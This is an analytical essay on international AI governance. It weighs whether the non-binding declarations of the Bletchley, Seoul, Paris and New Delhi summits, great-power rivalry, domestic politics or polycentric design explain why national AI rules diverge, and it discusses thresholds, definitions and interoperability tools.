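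Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, argues that seeking wide support usually dilutes a declaration's language, and that the need to satisfy 89 endorsers made the New Delhi Declaration's seven pillars "broad and generic". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) points out that the text calls for equitable AI but avoids the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few economies and companies. The signatories' interests differ sharply on that subject. Sharma nevertheless values what the hosts got in return, a single text endorsed by the United States, China and Russia.

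*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. Seoul had the fewest endorsers, ten countries and the EU, and kept nearly all of the safety language. Paris had about 60 endorsers and New Delhi more than 90. This fits the idea that larger groups agree on less, but four texts are a very small sample, and the hosts changed along with the number of endorsers. India wanted a summit about access to AI and might have left out safety even with ten signatories. Counting a phrase also measures what a text is about, not how precise it is.

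The vague wording and the wide support are therefore plain to see, while the bargain between them is a reasonable inference.

### Shared words, separate meanings

Well before the first summit, people were agreeing on words but disagreeing about their meaning. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of ethics guidelines, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents from companies, public agencies, professional societies and other bodies. One researcher attached 3,457 codes to passages in the documents, 1,180 of which concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted the codes into 11 principles.

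Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, but these five each appeared in more than half.

Jobin and colleagues found much less agreement when they looked at what the writers meant. The writers differed over how to interpret a principle, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Under "transparency", some wanted developers to disclose source code, and others asked about the use of data, the limits of a system or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit groups tended to propose audits, while companies tended to propose technical solutions. Some recommendations also conflicted. For example, developers can reduce bias by gathering larger and more varied datasets, but it is hard to do this and also give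 people more control over their own data.

The survey provides only limited evidence about summits. Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting documents in April 2019 and included texts in only five European languages. Only eight of these came from intergovernmental or supranational bodies. The survey also describes disagreement at one moment, so it cannot show that vague principles caused anyone to write separate rules.

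But governments also differ in what they require in the name of transparency, according to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025). The EU requires technical documentation and an assessment of high-risk systems, while the UK leaves the details to regulators in each sector. Chinese policies often put national security and "core socialist values" ahead of public disclosure.

The word "safe" is an even better example, because China signed the Bletchley declaration, in which governments agreed that AI should be safe. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that Chinese computer scientists have long used one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English speakers noticed a change of priorities, but a Chinese translator following the usual practice could have used the same name for both.

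Chinese regulators also use the word "safety" to cover political control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a Chinese standard and a set of sample safety questions marketed as a supplement to it. The questions test, among other things, whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed AI safety commitments the previous December contributed to the standard. A company could therefore truthfully claim to support AI safety while training its model to avoid political criticism, a meaning of safety that few of the other governments at Bletchley would have had in mind.

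The meanings do overlap. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) finds that experts in both countries share an understanding of some concrete dangers, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that China has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The declaration is also hard to blame for the difference its signatories left unresolved, because China's generative AI measures, which restrict content, had taken effect three months before Bletchley.

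The critics have a better case on numerical thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) interprets the Seoul texts as making it a next step for states to define risk thresholds and agree on how to respond to them. The EU adopted its threshold of 10^25 operations the month after Seoul, in a law it had been working on since 2021, so the summit came too late to influence it. South Korea, which had co-hosted the summit, passed its law that December and later settled on a threshold ten times higher. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model therefore has extra duties in the EU but none of the matching ones in South Korea. The two laws diverge but don't conflict, since the developer can follow the EU's rules in both places. Still, they diverged after governments had promised to work on thresholds together.

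### How hard the separate systems are to change

The argument also depends on governments becoming attached to the institutions and laws they create, but so far they have changed them rather easily. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute within days of the Paris summit, fifteen months after creating it. The United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Singh and colleagues see these changes, and the EU's November 2025 proposal to amend its AI Act, as signs of a wider change in approach to AI safety. The EU also scaled back a planned law on AI liability, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), and Colorado replaced its AI law before it ever applied.

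Critics can fairly reply that governments made these changes for their own reasons, such as industry complaints or a new administration, and that changing a law to please domestic companies is easier than changing it to match a foreign one. One aim of the EU amendments was to centralise oversight in the AI Office, which shows that lawmakers will reopen a law to reduce fragmentation. But the EU has a legislature that can do this for all its members, and no comparable body covers both the EU and South Korea.

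Companies may be more attached to existing rules than governments are, because they have paid for software, staff and legal advice to comply with them. This is a plausible inference, but companies that have to follow several sets of rules also have a reason to lobby for a single set.

### Whether a signed text reduces the pressure to negotiate

The AI Now Institute makes this part of the argument most directly, warning that official approval of voluntary schemes "can create the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. Csernatoni's term "governance spectacle" expresses much the same idea. This part of the argument is the hardest to test because it concerns negotiations that did not take place. Supporting it would require evidence that a minister dropped a proposal for common rules because a declaration seemed to have dealt with the matter, or at least that governments negotiated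 less after each summit.

Some developments count against this view. Between the Seoul and Paris summits, governments began signing a binding Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. Csernatoni herself calls the treaty promising but weakly enforced. The UN General Assembly has also confirmed the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI. The summits did not prevent the treaty or the panel, although the governments involved might have been more ambitious without the summits.

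It is also unclear who believed the illusion, since reporters described the New Delhi declaration as non-binding from the start. The illusion could still mislead people who read only the headlines, or officials with an excuse to do nothing, but the critics mostly assume this effect rather than demonstrate it.

### New initiatives at every summit

The number of initiatives has clearly grown. The Bletchley summit produced a British safety institute and a scientific report on advanced AI, and the Seoul summit added a network of safety institutes and company commitments. Research ICT Africa records that the Paris summit produced Current AI, a public-interest programme with $400 million, and a Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI with 91 partners, including 37 tech companies and 11 governments.

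The New Delhi summit then added the charter, platforms, playbooks and principles attached to its declaration. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter, just over a quarter of the number that backed the declaration. Thirteen companies signed separate commitments on sharing usage data and testing models in more languages. These exist alongside the earlier Seoul commitments on severe risks, which 16 companies signed.

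The way the summits are organized encourages this. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) write that hosts are chosen ad hoc and that there is no permanent secretariat. Each host shapes its own agenda, and no office is responsible for tracking what earlier signatories promised. Velasco and colleagues recommend a small core team that stays on between summits. They also think hosts' freedom helped the early summits win high-level political support, so a fixed structure could make that support harder to win.

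Continuity between the declarations is correspondingly weak. The Paris signatories only "noted" the earlier voluntary commitments on safety, a response that eTrade for all considers just short of ignoring them. It welcomes the change because it thinks the earlier summits spent too much time on speculative dangers.

Older initiatives sometimes lapse even if nobody formally closes them. Singh and colleagues warn that the Global AI Impact Commons, New Delhi's library of successful AI projects, needs constant curation, a permanent institutional home and stable funding. Their warning deserves attention because their own institute, Carnegie India, helped build the library. The library also sets no rules. Maciel is right about the crowding, but most of these initiatives add to the number of bodies without adding rules.

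### Whether a stronger text was within reach

The critics also need governments to have been capable of agreeing on something firmer, and here their case is weakest.

Anne Bouverot, who headed the Paris summit, had called for a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. Governments agreed to nothing like it in Paris. In New Delhi, President Lula of Brazil argued for a stronger multilateral approach. Tech Policy Press' *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* concludes that this agenda "was forsaken where it mattered most".

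The United States rejected global governance at the same summit, and Singh and colleagues see little interest in a global watchdog, especially among the countries that lead in AI. Csernatoni also doubts that a unified framework is possible, given governments' rivalry and different values. If that doubt is justified, the declarations recorded a division that already existed.

The critics could argue more modestly that the ten countries at the Seoul leaders' session and the EU might have agreed on one training threshold or a common definition of severe risk without creating a new institution. If the hosts had removed such a definition from a draft to gain signatures, that would be strong evidence for the critics. The New Delhi draft of 10 February, from the last days of the negotiation, contains no such definition.

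### Weak commitments as a first stage

Like Kak, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, wants binding law, but he judged the New Delhi text more favourably. He told AFP that its commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that having any at all mattered most. He said countries should now build on them "to develop binding legal commitments". An article in Science India defends the non-binding design on similar grounds, arguing that "normative convergence often precedes enforceable architecture", meaning that governments often get used to a principle before they accept an obligation.

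The complaint about shared words also has a theoretical reply. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends "incompletely theorized agreements", a legal idea in which people cooperate without settling their deeper disagreements. The paper applies it to researchers who worry about near-term AI risks and those who worry about long-term ones, but governments could use it too. China and Britain could agree that a model should not help anyone make a pathogen without sharing a political philosophy. However, the idea works best when people agree on what to do and differ about why, and the summit signatories have mostly agreed on general aims and left open what anyone must do.

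The company commitments are the best example of promises becoming firmer. The Seoul commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, as Ritchie and colleagues describe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is guidance for a binding law, then built on commitments from the summits, according to Velasco and colleagues.

The declarations have not become firmer. In 2023 the signatories resolved to cooperate on frontier risks, and in 2026 they took note of voluntary initiatives on other subjects. Russell could reply that four summits in under three years are too few to judge by, and that many more governments now take part. But even the commitments that gained force did so inside the EU's legal system. If other governments turn the same commitments into law, each will do so through its own legislature. The laws will still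 be separate, though they may be more alike than if the summits had never met.

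## The view that rivalry and domestic politics are the cause

Critics of the summits may be blaming them for a problem that rivalry and domestic politics cause. On this view, governments write separate laws because they compete with one another over AI and answer to different voters, companies and legal traditions. They refuse to put anything firm into a common text for the same reasons, and the separate laws would exist even without the summits.

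If rivalry is the main cause of fragmentation, the widest differences should be between competitors such as the United States and China. If domestic politics is the main cause, close allies should also write different rules, and a country's position should change when its government does.

### Rules that came before the summits

The summit declarations cannot have caused the EU and China to start out with different approaches to AI governance, whatever effect they had later, because both approaches predate the first summit in November 2023. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and China's generative AI measures took effect in August 2023. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), which the law professor Pierre Larouche wrote for the Brussels think tank CERRE, traces China's approach back to a national plan from 2017.

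But the dates don't show that the two had to stay apart, because governments kept writing and amending AI rules after Bletchley and could have brought them closer together. Lawmakers do sometimes rework their rules. The EU's legislators, for example, added the chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because the Commission had drafted its proposal for systems that one company builds mostly by itself.

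American states have also borrowed from the EU and from each other. California's 2025 law on frontier developers has definitions that parallel the EU's, according to CERRE, although its threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times higher. New York's lawmakers began with a bill similar to one California's governor had vetoed, then brought the final version closer to the law California enacted. Larouche thinks they wanted to reduce friction between the two states.

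So later rules could have been aligned, which weakens the timing argument. The timing shows that the declarations did not start the divergence, but it does not rule out that they helped it continue. Still, alignment is harder for governments that regard each other as security threats. New York and California do not, and they share a national market and many of the same companies.

### Clashing interests and overlapping institutions

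In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of obstacle to cooperation. First-order cooperation problems arise because there is no government above states. Each state has to guess what the others intend and whether anyone will enforce an agreement, and cooperation depends on their interests and how much they trust each other. Second-order cooperation problems come from the institutions states have built to help them cooperate, which may be outdated or overlap.

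Suppose countries A and B each have a company that trains powerful models, and both governments are considering a six-month safety test before release. Each government worries that the other country's company will skip the test and take the lead, which is a first-order problem. If A and B instead trust each other but belong to two organisations with incompatible testing standards, they have a second-order problem. Merging the standards would solve the second-order problem, but it would not reduce the fear of cheating in the first case.

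Roberts and colleagues think AI is especially prone to first-order problems because the same breakthrough can bring both economic and military advantages. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to slow China's AI development. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate complained that these controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. President Trump described the American side of the problem in September 2026, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

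Second-order problems are also easy to find. Since the Second World War, governments have created many international bodies, and new ones often duplicate the work of older ones. At least four organisations, including the International Organization for Standardization and the International Telecommunication Union, have worked on AI standards, so companies can choose whichever body suits them best.

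Better institutions can make promises easier to check, but governments must first agree to make them. Nobody can force a state to sign, so a text that many states sign can be only as demanding as the least willing signatory will accept.

Every member of the G20 supports fairness in AI, for example, but Roberts and colleagues write that the EU implements this principle by banning facial recognition, while China, in the name of social stability, permits technology that recognises ethnicity. The EU's final law is narrower and bans only some uses of facial recognition, but these include sorting individuals by race inferred from their biometric data, so the contrast holds. A declaration that defined fairness clearly enough to settle the matter would have lost the support of either the EU or China.

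Rivalry can't explain all the disagreement, because allies disagree too. Roberts and colleagues point out that G7 members have differed over what kind of international instrument to write. They also note that the capacity to build and regulate AI is so concentrated that agreement among China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. That should in principle be easier than agreement on global health, where many more governments matter. But the three prefer different policies, even though the EU and the United States are allies.

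Roberts and colleagues argue that fragmentation, though a symptom, also makes cooperation harder. When they wrote, China was outside the Global Partnership on AI, and no Chinese company belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry-led group. They took this as a sign that two separate systems were forming. They also call the obstacles "significant—though not insurmountable", because institutions that help states communicate can ease first-order problems. If they are right, a weak declaration may be a missed chance to build trust, even if it did not cause the distrust.

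### State control and private power

Larouche, writing for CERRE, explains in more detail why governments want different things. He begins with six policy objectives: preventing harm, protecting fundamental rights, promoting innovation, supporting industry, managing AI's effects on society, and protecting national security and digital sovereignty. Every government he studies has all six but ranks them differently. For example, China has put innovation and leadership first since 2017, and the EU's AI Act is mainly about preventing harm and protecting rights.

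Larouche then charts how much direct control the state has over AI on the vertical axis and how concentrated power is among private companies on the horizontal axis. A government can move up the chart by regulating, or left by using competition law to weaken dominant companies. Finally, he considers whether each government wants common international rules, and on whose terms.

| Government | State control | Private power | Attitude to common rules |
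|---|---|---|---|
| China | Strong | Counted as dispersed, because companies serve the state's aims | Wants a global system under the UN, but does not expressly call for the same policies everywhere |
| United States (federal) | Growing | Concentrated, but increasingly tied to the state's aims | Accepts cooperation that follows American priorities |
| European Union | Strong, through the AI Act | Concentrated, though competition law pushes against it | Hoped its own rules would become a global benchmark |
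| "Middle powers", such as the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore | Limited | Concentrated, mostly in foreign companies | Want harmonised rules and prefer soft law |

The last column helps to explain why the summits produce non-binding declarations. Middle powers depend on AI from companies they can't easily control, so common rules would protect them, but they prefer soft law partly because heavy regulation would mostly burden their own smaller companies. The United States and China need common rules less and have more reason to fear being bound by them.

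The framework also takes domestic changes into account. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in 2025. That July, his administration published an action plan that presents AI as a race the country must win. In Europe, Mario Draghi called for cutting back the AI Act in his 2024 report on competitiveness, and the Commission later proposed the amendments that became the Digital Omnibus. Larouche attributes none of these changes to a summit declaration.

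Larouche assigned the positions on the chart by judgement, though, without measuring either axis. He counts private power in China as dispersed despite its very large technology companies, because in his view the state has authority over them. His placement of the United States near China depends on one reading of the action plan. He acknowledges another reading, in which large companies have captured federal policy, but finds it less convincing. Dependence on foreign companies also does not force a government into soft law. South Korea, which Larouche does not name among the middle powers, has a binding statute that covers foreign developers.

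Some companies with an interest in these questions backed the work. CERRE discloses that the project received support or input from Amazon, Microsoft, the Indian IT company TCS and Belgium's telecoms regulator, and input from Samsung, but says they bear no responsibility for the contents. Larouche recommends that the EU move towards moderate state control, which technology companies would probably welcome. He also wants firm enforcement of competition law against dominant digital companies, which Amazon and Microsoft have less reason to welcome. The funding is a reason for caution about the recommendations, but readers can more easily check the description of what governments want against those governments' laws and speeches.

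### One vocabulary, different objects

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that rivalry alone cannot explain the fragmentation. In their view, the EU, the United States and China use the same words to regulate different things. They examined official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

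Guo and Zhang moved a window of 15 terms through each collection of texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then scored each pair with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two terms appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means neither appears without the other. Suppose "safety" and "health" each appear in 10% of windows. By chance, they would appear together in 1% of windows. If they appear together in 5%, the score is about 0.54.

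The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (a score of 0.517) and "robustness" in the American texts (0.383). In the Chinese texts, the term closest to *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang also linked the terms into networks and ranked them by the influence of their connections. "Conformity assessment", the check that a product meets legal requirements before sale, ranked highest in the EU texts. "Education" and "employment" ranked highest in the American texts, and generated content ranked highest in the Chinese texts.

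Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU regulates AI as a product to be certified, the United States as a system to be made reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that officials have no common measure for comparing the three regimes' ideas of safety. If they are right, even officials who wanted to cooperate would struggle to do so, and a shared declaration could hide the difficulty from them.

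The American result is based on very little text. The word "safety" appears only 26 times in the American collection, compared with 154 times in the EU's and 196 times for *anquan* in China's. "Robustness" appears in 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". Because each window covers 15 terms and moves one term at a time, a word that occurs once normally appears in 15 windows. The strongest American association therefore probably comes from a single passage. The EU result is based on much more text, since "health" appears in 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety". But the AI Act often uses the set phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which would raise the score by itself.

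Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from enforcement and that they studied texts from only three jurisdictions and a short period. They do not give a full list of the documents, and one of the American texts they name is the executive order that Trump revoked. Their general point is still plausible because it fits what the laws require. The EU built its rules for high-risk systems on its older product safety law, and China's rules focus on services and their content.

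Proponents of this view go too far, however, when they claim that technical adjustments cannot align the regimes. The EU and China, for example, impose largely overlapping duties to label AI-generated content. Governments with different ideas of safety can evidently adopt similar rules for a particular problem.

### What an American signature shows

The United States is a useful test because it refused one declaration and signed the next. DW (2025) reported that the Paris statement called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and asked governments to take international frameworks into account. The University of Oxford's expert comment *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* suggests that some might see "ideological bias" in the references to inclusion and international frameworks. Trump had taken office three weeks before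 the summit and had promised to remove such bias from federal policy.

A year later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Its delegate, Michael Kratsios, directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The day before the declaration was adopted, he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also argued that AI governance "must be local" and criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its "general atmosphere of fear". He warned other governments against international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that took away their self-determination.

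He had little to object to in the New Delhi text, which kept its measures voluntary and respected national sovereignty. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) adds that the signatories did not mention the Global Dialogue or the UN's new scientific panel on AI. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, sees the omission as a sign of deeper fragmentation. The omission also made the text easier for Washington to sign, although this doesn't prove that American negotiators asked for it.

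The declaration may even have helped Kratsios sell American technology, which was his aim in New Delhi. He told governments that they could have "sovereign" AI by building on American chips and models, and announced financing and technical help for countries that bought them. A declaration about wider access to AI suited that offer.

Brookings took the signature as a possible sign of openness to voluntary cooperation. Later events support a narrower reading, that Washington is willing to sign soft law when the text expresses its own priorities. In June 2026 the administration presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of its technology partners (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In November it signed a supply-chain declaration with nine of them (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

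The US position on global governance did not change. In September 2026, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for superintelligence, Trump's preferred word for AI. He said that American representatives would regulate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that no global regulator would secure a prosperous future.

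The American signature is therefore better evidence of how little the New Delhi text required than of any change of mind in Washington, since a government that openly opposed global governance could sign it without giving anything up. The refusal in Paris is better evidence of the government's position, because it showed what language the new administration would not accept even without legal force.

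The sequence also helps to separate rivalry from domestic politics. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China but still signed at Bletchley, where China also signed, and at Seoul. Rivalry with China continued under Trump, but the US attitude to summit texts changed within weeks of his inauguration, which the change of government explains better than rivalry does.

The American case doesn't explain fragmentation everywhere, however. The Irish Times reports that in September 2026 more than 20 leaders, including Ireland's Micheál Martin, backed a call by the leaders of Norway and Finland for mandatory independent testing of frontier models before release. China did not join the call, although it supports a role for the UN. American opposition makes a firm text covering the leading American companies very unlikely, but it does not explain why the EU and South Korea, which both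 chose binding rules, set different thresholds for powerful models.

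## The view that separate processes work better than one system

The EU and South Korea set different training thresholds above which powerful models face extra duties, and nobody yet knows which is better. If every government had agreed on one threshold, a bad choice would have affected them all. With two in force, regulators may be able to see which one catches the models that cause trouble. Some scholars and policy analysts think the same reasoning applies to much of AI governance, so they want governments to agree on broad aims and then write and test their own rules. A loose declaration suits this approach because it records what governments agree on without fixing details that nobody understands well yet.

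Academics usually call such an arrangement polycentric governance, a concept developed by the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* applies it to AI, where many centres of decision-making have overlapping responsibilities and nobody has the final say over all of them. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a similar idea, but followers of Ostrom often add that the arrangement can work well.

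### A network of networks

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, which the Brookings Institution published as the Paris summit opened. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the leaders of OpenAI had called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate the most advanced AI. Kerry and colleagues consider such plans "premature and ill-suited" to a technology that changes so fast. They prefer a "network of networks", in which governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers work in many overlapping groups.

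Supporters of separate processes argue first that separate groups act quickly. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the G7 had adopted its Hiroshima principles and code, the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from developers, and governments had signed the Bletchley declaration. The EU's AI Act took three years from proposal to adoption. The quick texts were all voluntary, however, so the comparison partly reflects the difference between soft law and binding law. China's generative AI measures are better evidence, because one government acting alone went from a draft to binding rules in four months.

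Having separate groups also means that others can carry on if one stalls. The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with 15 members and some hope of becoming an AI counterpart to the UN's climate panel. In 2024 it combined its members and experts with the OECD's, and 44 governments now take part in the joint work.

Kerry and colleagues also expect overlapping efforts to produce "natural experiments", some of which will succeed and some fail. They think coalitions should form where interests align and then expand. For example, they expect no broad agreement on military AI until the United States and China agree, but they think the G7 could write a code for AI developers without waiting for China or the UN.

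Supporters of this view cite Metcalfe's law to explain why many connected groups might learn quickly. The law is a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of the number of points it connects. A set of *n* bodies forms *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten bodies form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Each pair could exchange warnings about a new danger, but their rules could also conflict, and officials need time to maintain every link. The law is a reason to have more bodies only if their staff use the connections.

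*From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that dispersed authority is also harder to capture. A company that wants weak rules has to persuade many governments instead of one central body. This partly answers Amba Kak's complaint about industry influence at the summits. However, a company can concentrate on the few governments that matter most to its business, and small governments may have fewer experts to argue back.

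Brookings discloses that Meta and Microsoft are donors, and its partner in the project, the Centre for European Policy Studies, lists Facebook, Google and Microsoft as donor members. Brookings says donations do not influence its findings. The companies' interests are mixed in any case, since voluntary codes cost them little but complying with dozens of separate rulebooks is expensive.

### What the internet comparison supports

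Kerry and colleagues take as their main precedent the internet, which no central authority governs. Engineers and other specialists in several organisations agree on technical protocols, and a non-profit corporation called ICANN manages domain names and addresses. The US government once appointed ICANN's board, but later gave up its role and left the board accountable to "the stakeholders of the internet". Kerry worked on that change, first as a government official and then at the law firm that advised on it.

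Kerry and colleagues concede that the internet's network effects helped harmful information spread, and that engineers had to add security and privacy protections long after people had come to depend on the system. That delay is especially worrying for AI. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect that adding safety measures after deployment would be far harder than building them in. Kerry and colleagues also acknowledge that AI raises a much wider range of policy questions than internet protocols do, and that governments therefore need a larger role.

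The comparison is also limited because AI safety rules, unlike internet protocols, have no built-in penalty for ignoring them. The internet's networks can connect because they all use the same basic protocols. A network that rejects them cannot exchange traffic with the rest, so no one has to enforce the protocols. An AI developer that ignores Country A's safety rules may lose customers there, but its model works just as well everywhere else.

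The internet is more fragmented above the technical level. An opinion article in China Daily cites the "splintering of global internet rules" as a warning for AI. The internet is therefore good evidence for combining a few shared technical standards with wide freedom elsewhere, but weaker evidence that separate laws will become compatible by themselves.

### Sovereignty and resignation

Kerry and colleagues value separate rules largely because they may help governments find better ones. The sovereignty argument is that states should choose their own rules because their needs and values differ, even if no one learns anything from the results. A country with very few doctors might reasonably approve a diagnostic program whose error rate would be unacceptable in a country with many.

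This argument matters particularly to poorer countries. Kerry and colleagues observe that while some rich countries associate AI with existential risk, most countries with little AI see going without it as the greater danger. Blomquist and colleagues report a related fear that safety requirements could delay access to AI's economic benefits. Developing countries raised a similar objection to limits on carbon emissions, which the UN climate convention addressed through the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow negotiations, less experimentation and less flexibility to adapt rules to local conditions among the drawbacks of international coordination.

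Governments have used their freedom to take different approaches. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds six patterns. South Korea has a general statute, for example, while the UK and Australia spread their rules over many lesser instruments. Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have binding rules for particular sectors and soft law for AI in general. Chile and Nigeria each have a single proposal and nothing in force, so neither is testing an approach yet.

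The sovereignty argument is hard to reconcile with the argument from experiments. Gasser points out that cultural values and existing laws limit how well one country's AI rules can be transplanted to another. If so, Nigeria may learn very little from a rule that succeeds in Norway. If the two countries are similar enough for the lesson to carry over, they have less need for different rules. Defenders of separate processes can avoid this problem by looking for lessons on narrow technical questions that have the same answer in both countries, such as whether a hidden label on an AI-generated photo survives file compression.

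Sovereignty also justifies a government's choices mainly when its own people bear the consequences. It is a much weaker justification for letting a company release a model that criminals abroad can use.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* offers a more resigned view. It treats incompatible rules in the EU, China, American states and elsewhere as "the new reality", and predicts that the companies that learn to deal with them will shape AI's future. It also predicts that governance will develop where people use AI, such as in banks' credit decisions, drug laboratories and hospitals, rather than at summits.

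The survey of twenty middle powers gives this prediction some support, since a quarter of the instruments govern a single sector. In places without a general AI law, the existing rules come from bodies such as financial supervisors and courts. But even if governments cannot avoid incompatible rules, that would not make those rules desirable. A large bank can pay lawyers to deal with ten regimes, while a company like Orrin, with its one hiring program, might leave some markets. The Council also describes different rules as incompatible, although many are only divergent.

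### What it takes to connect separate rules

If no authority oversees the separate regimes, officials have to connect them in other ways. In Orrin's two markets, for example, they would have to connect Country A's audit requirement with Country B's notice requirement.

The two countries first need shared definitions. They cannot compare reports of harm if one counts only proven discrimination and the other counts every complaint. The OECD has provided a common starting point by defining AI as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an expert meeting whose participants wanted similar agreement on what counts as an AI incident, including how a near miss differs from a failure.

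Common standards go further, because they specify how to run a test. A and B could use the same method to measure bias and still set different pass marks. The main international committee on AI standards, which two standards organisations run jointly, had members from 59 countries in early 2025. It had published 21 standards and was working on eight more, according to Kerry and colleagues.

The third connection is mutual recognition, such as when B accepts A's audit as evidence. B's officials would want to know how A licenses auditors before agreeing. B can check the work more easily if Orrin publishes its test methods and results.

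Participants at the meeting also disagreed about how far to take such connections. One argued that "interoperability" properly describes technical systems that exchange information, and that laws should instead aim for compatibility, meaning that different rules can coexist. Without this distinction, an official could present a political choice, such as whether applicants have a right to an explanation, as a technical requirement.

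Governments are still in the early stages of this work. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability", according to a UN transcript. It wanted governments to make progress on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation and compatible incident reporting before the next Dialogue in 2027, while preparing for mutual recognition of tests and audits. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested a similar mechanism, with minimum disclosure standards and a UN platform to help governments use it. The summit declarations encourage such cooperation but set up no procedure for mutual recognition.

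Competition law shows that such connections can develop without a world regulator. ProMarket describes how the OECD and the International Competition Network, a forum for competition authorities, helped national merger rules converge. Companies and governments had a strong reason to cooperate because a single authority could block a large international merger. An AI regulator usually has less power abroad. It can keep a product out of its own market, but the developer can still sell it elsewhere.

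### Anchors and Hooks

*Decoding AI Governance*, a draft that the non-profit Partnership on AI published jointly with Microsoft, proposes a way to find and strengthen these connections. It first arranges AI governance texts in a "stack" by how abstract they are, with international declarations at the top, legislation in the middle and detailed technical standards at the bottom. It then adds the subject of each text, such as transparency or safety, to make a "map" that shows policymakers where texts cluster and where there are gaps.

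The third tool, called Anchors and Hooks, traces how the texts relate. An anchor is a text that other efforts build on. A hook is a text that extends an anchor to another subject or another level of the stack. The same text can be both.

The Hiroshima process is the draft's main example. The G7's code lists 11 actions for AI developers, including identifying and reducing risks. The OECD then turned the code into a public reporting framework with 39 questions and launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025. Tanner and colleagues explain that the framework can be an anchor for other texts on managing risk, and a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

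A company that describes in its Hiroshima report how it tests a new model for dangerous capabilities could reuse much of that description in the documentation the EU requires. If a third government asked for the same information in the same format, the company would not have to start again. However, a Hiroshima report does not by itself satisfy the EU's law, and companies decide how much to reveal in it.

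Participants at the expert meeting warned against "anchor inflation", in which officials call so many texts foundational that the label no longer helps anyone choose among them. They thought the OECD's AI principles and definition came closest to a universal anchor. They also suggested documents that match one framework's requirements to another's, so that companies can see when work done for one largely satisfies the other.

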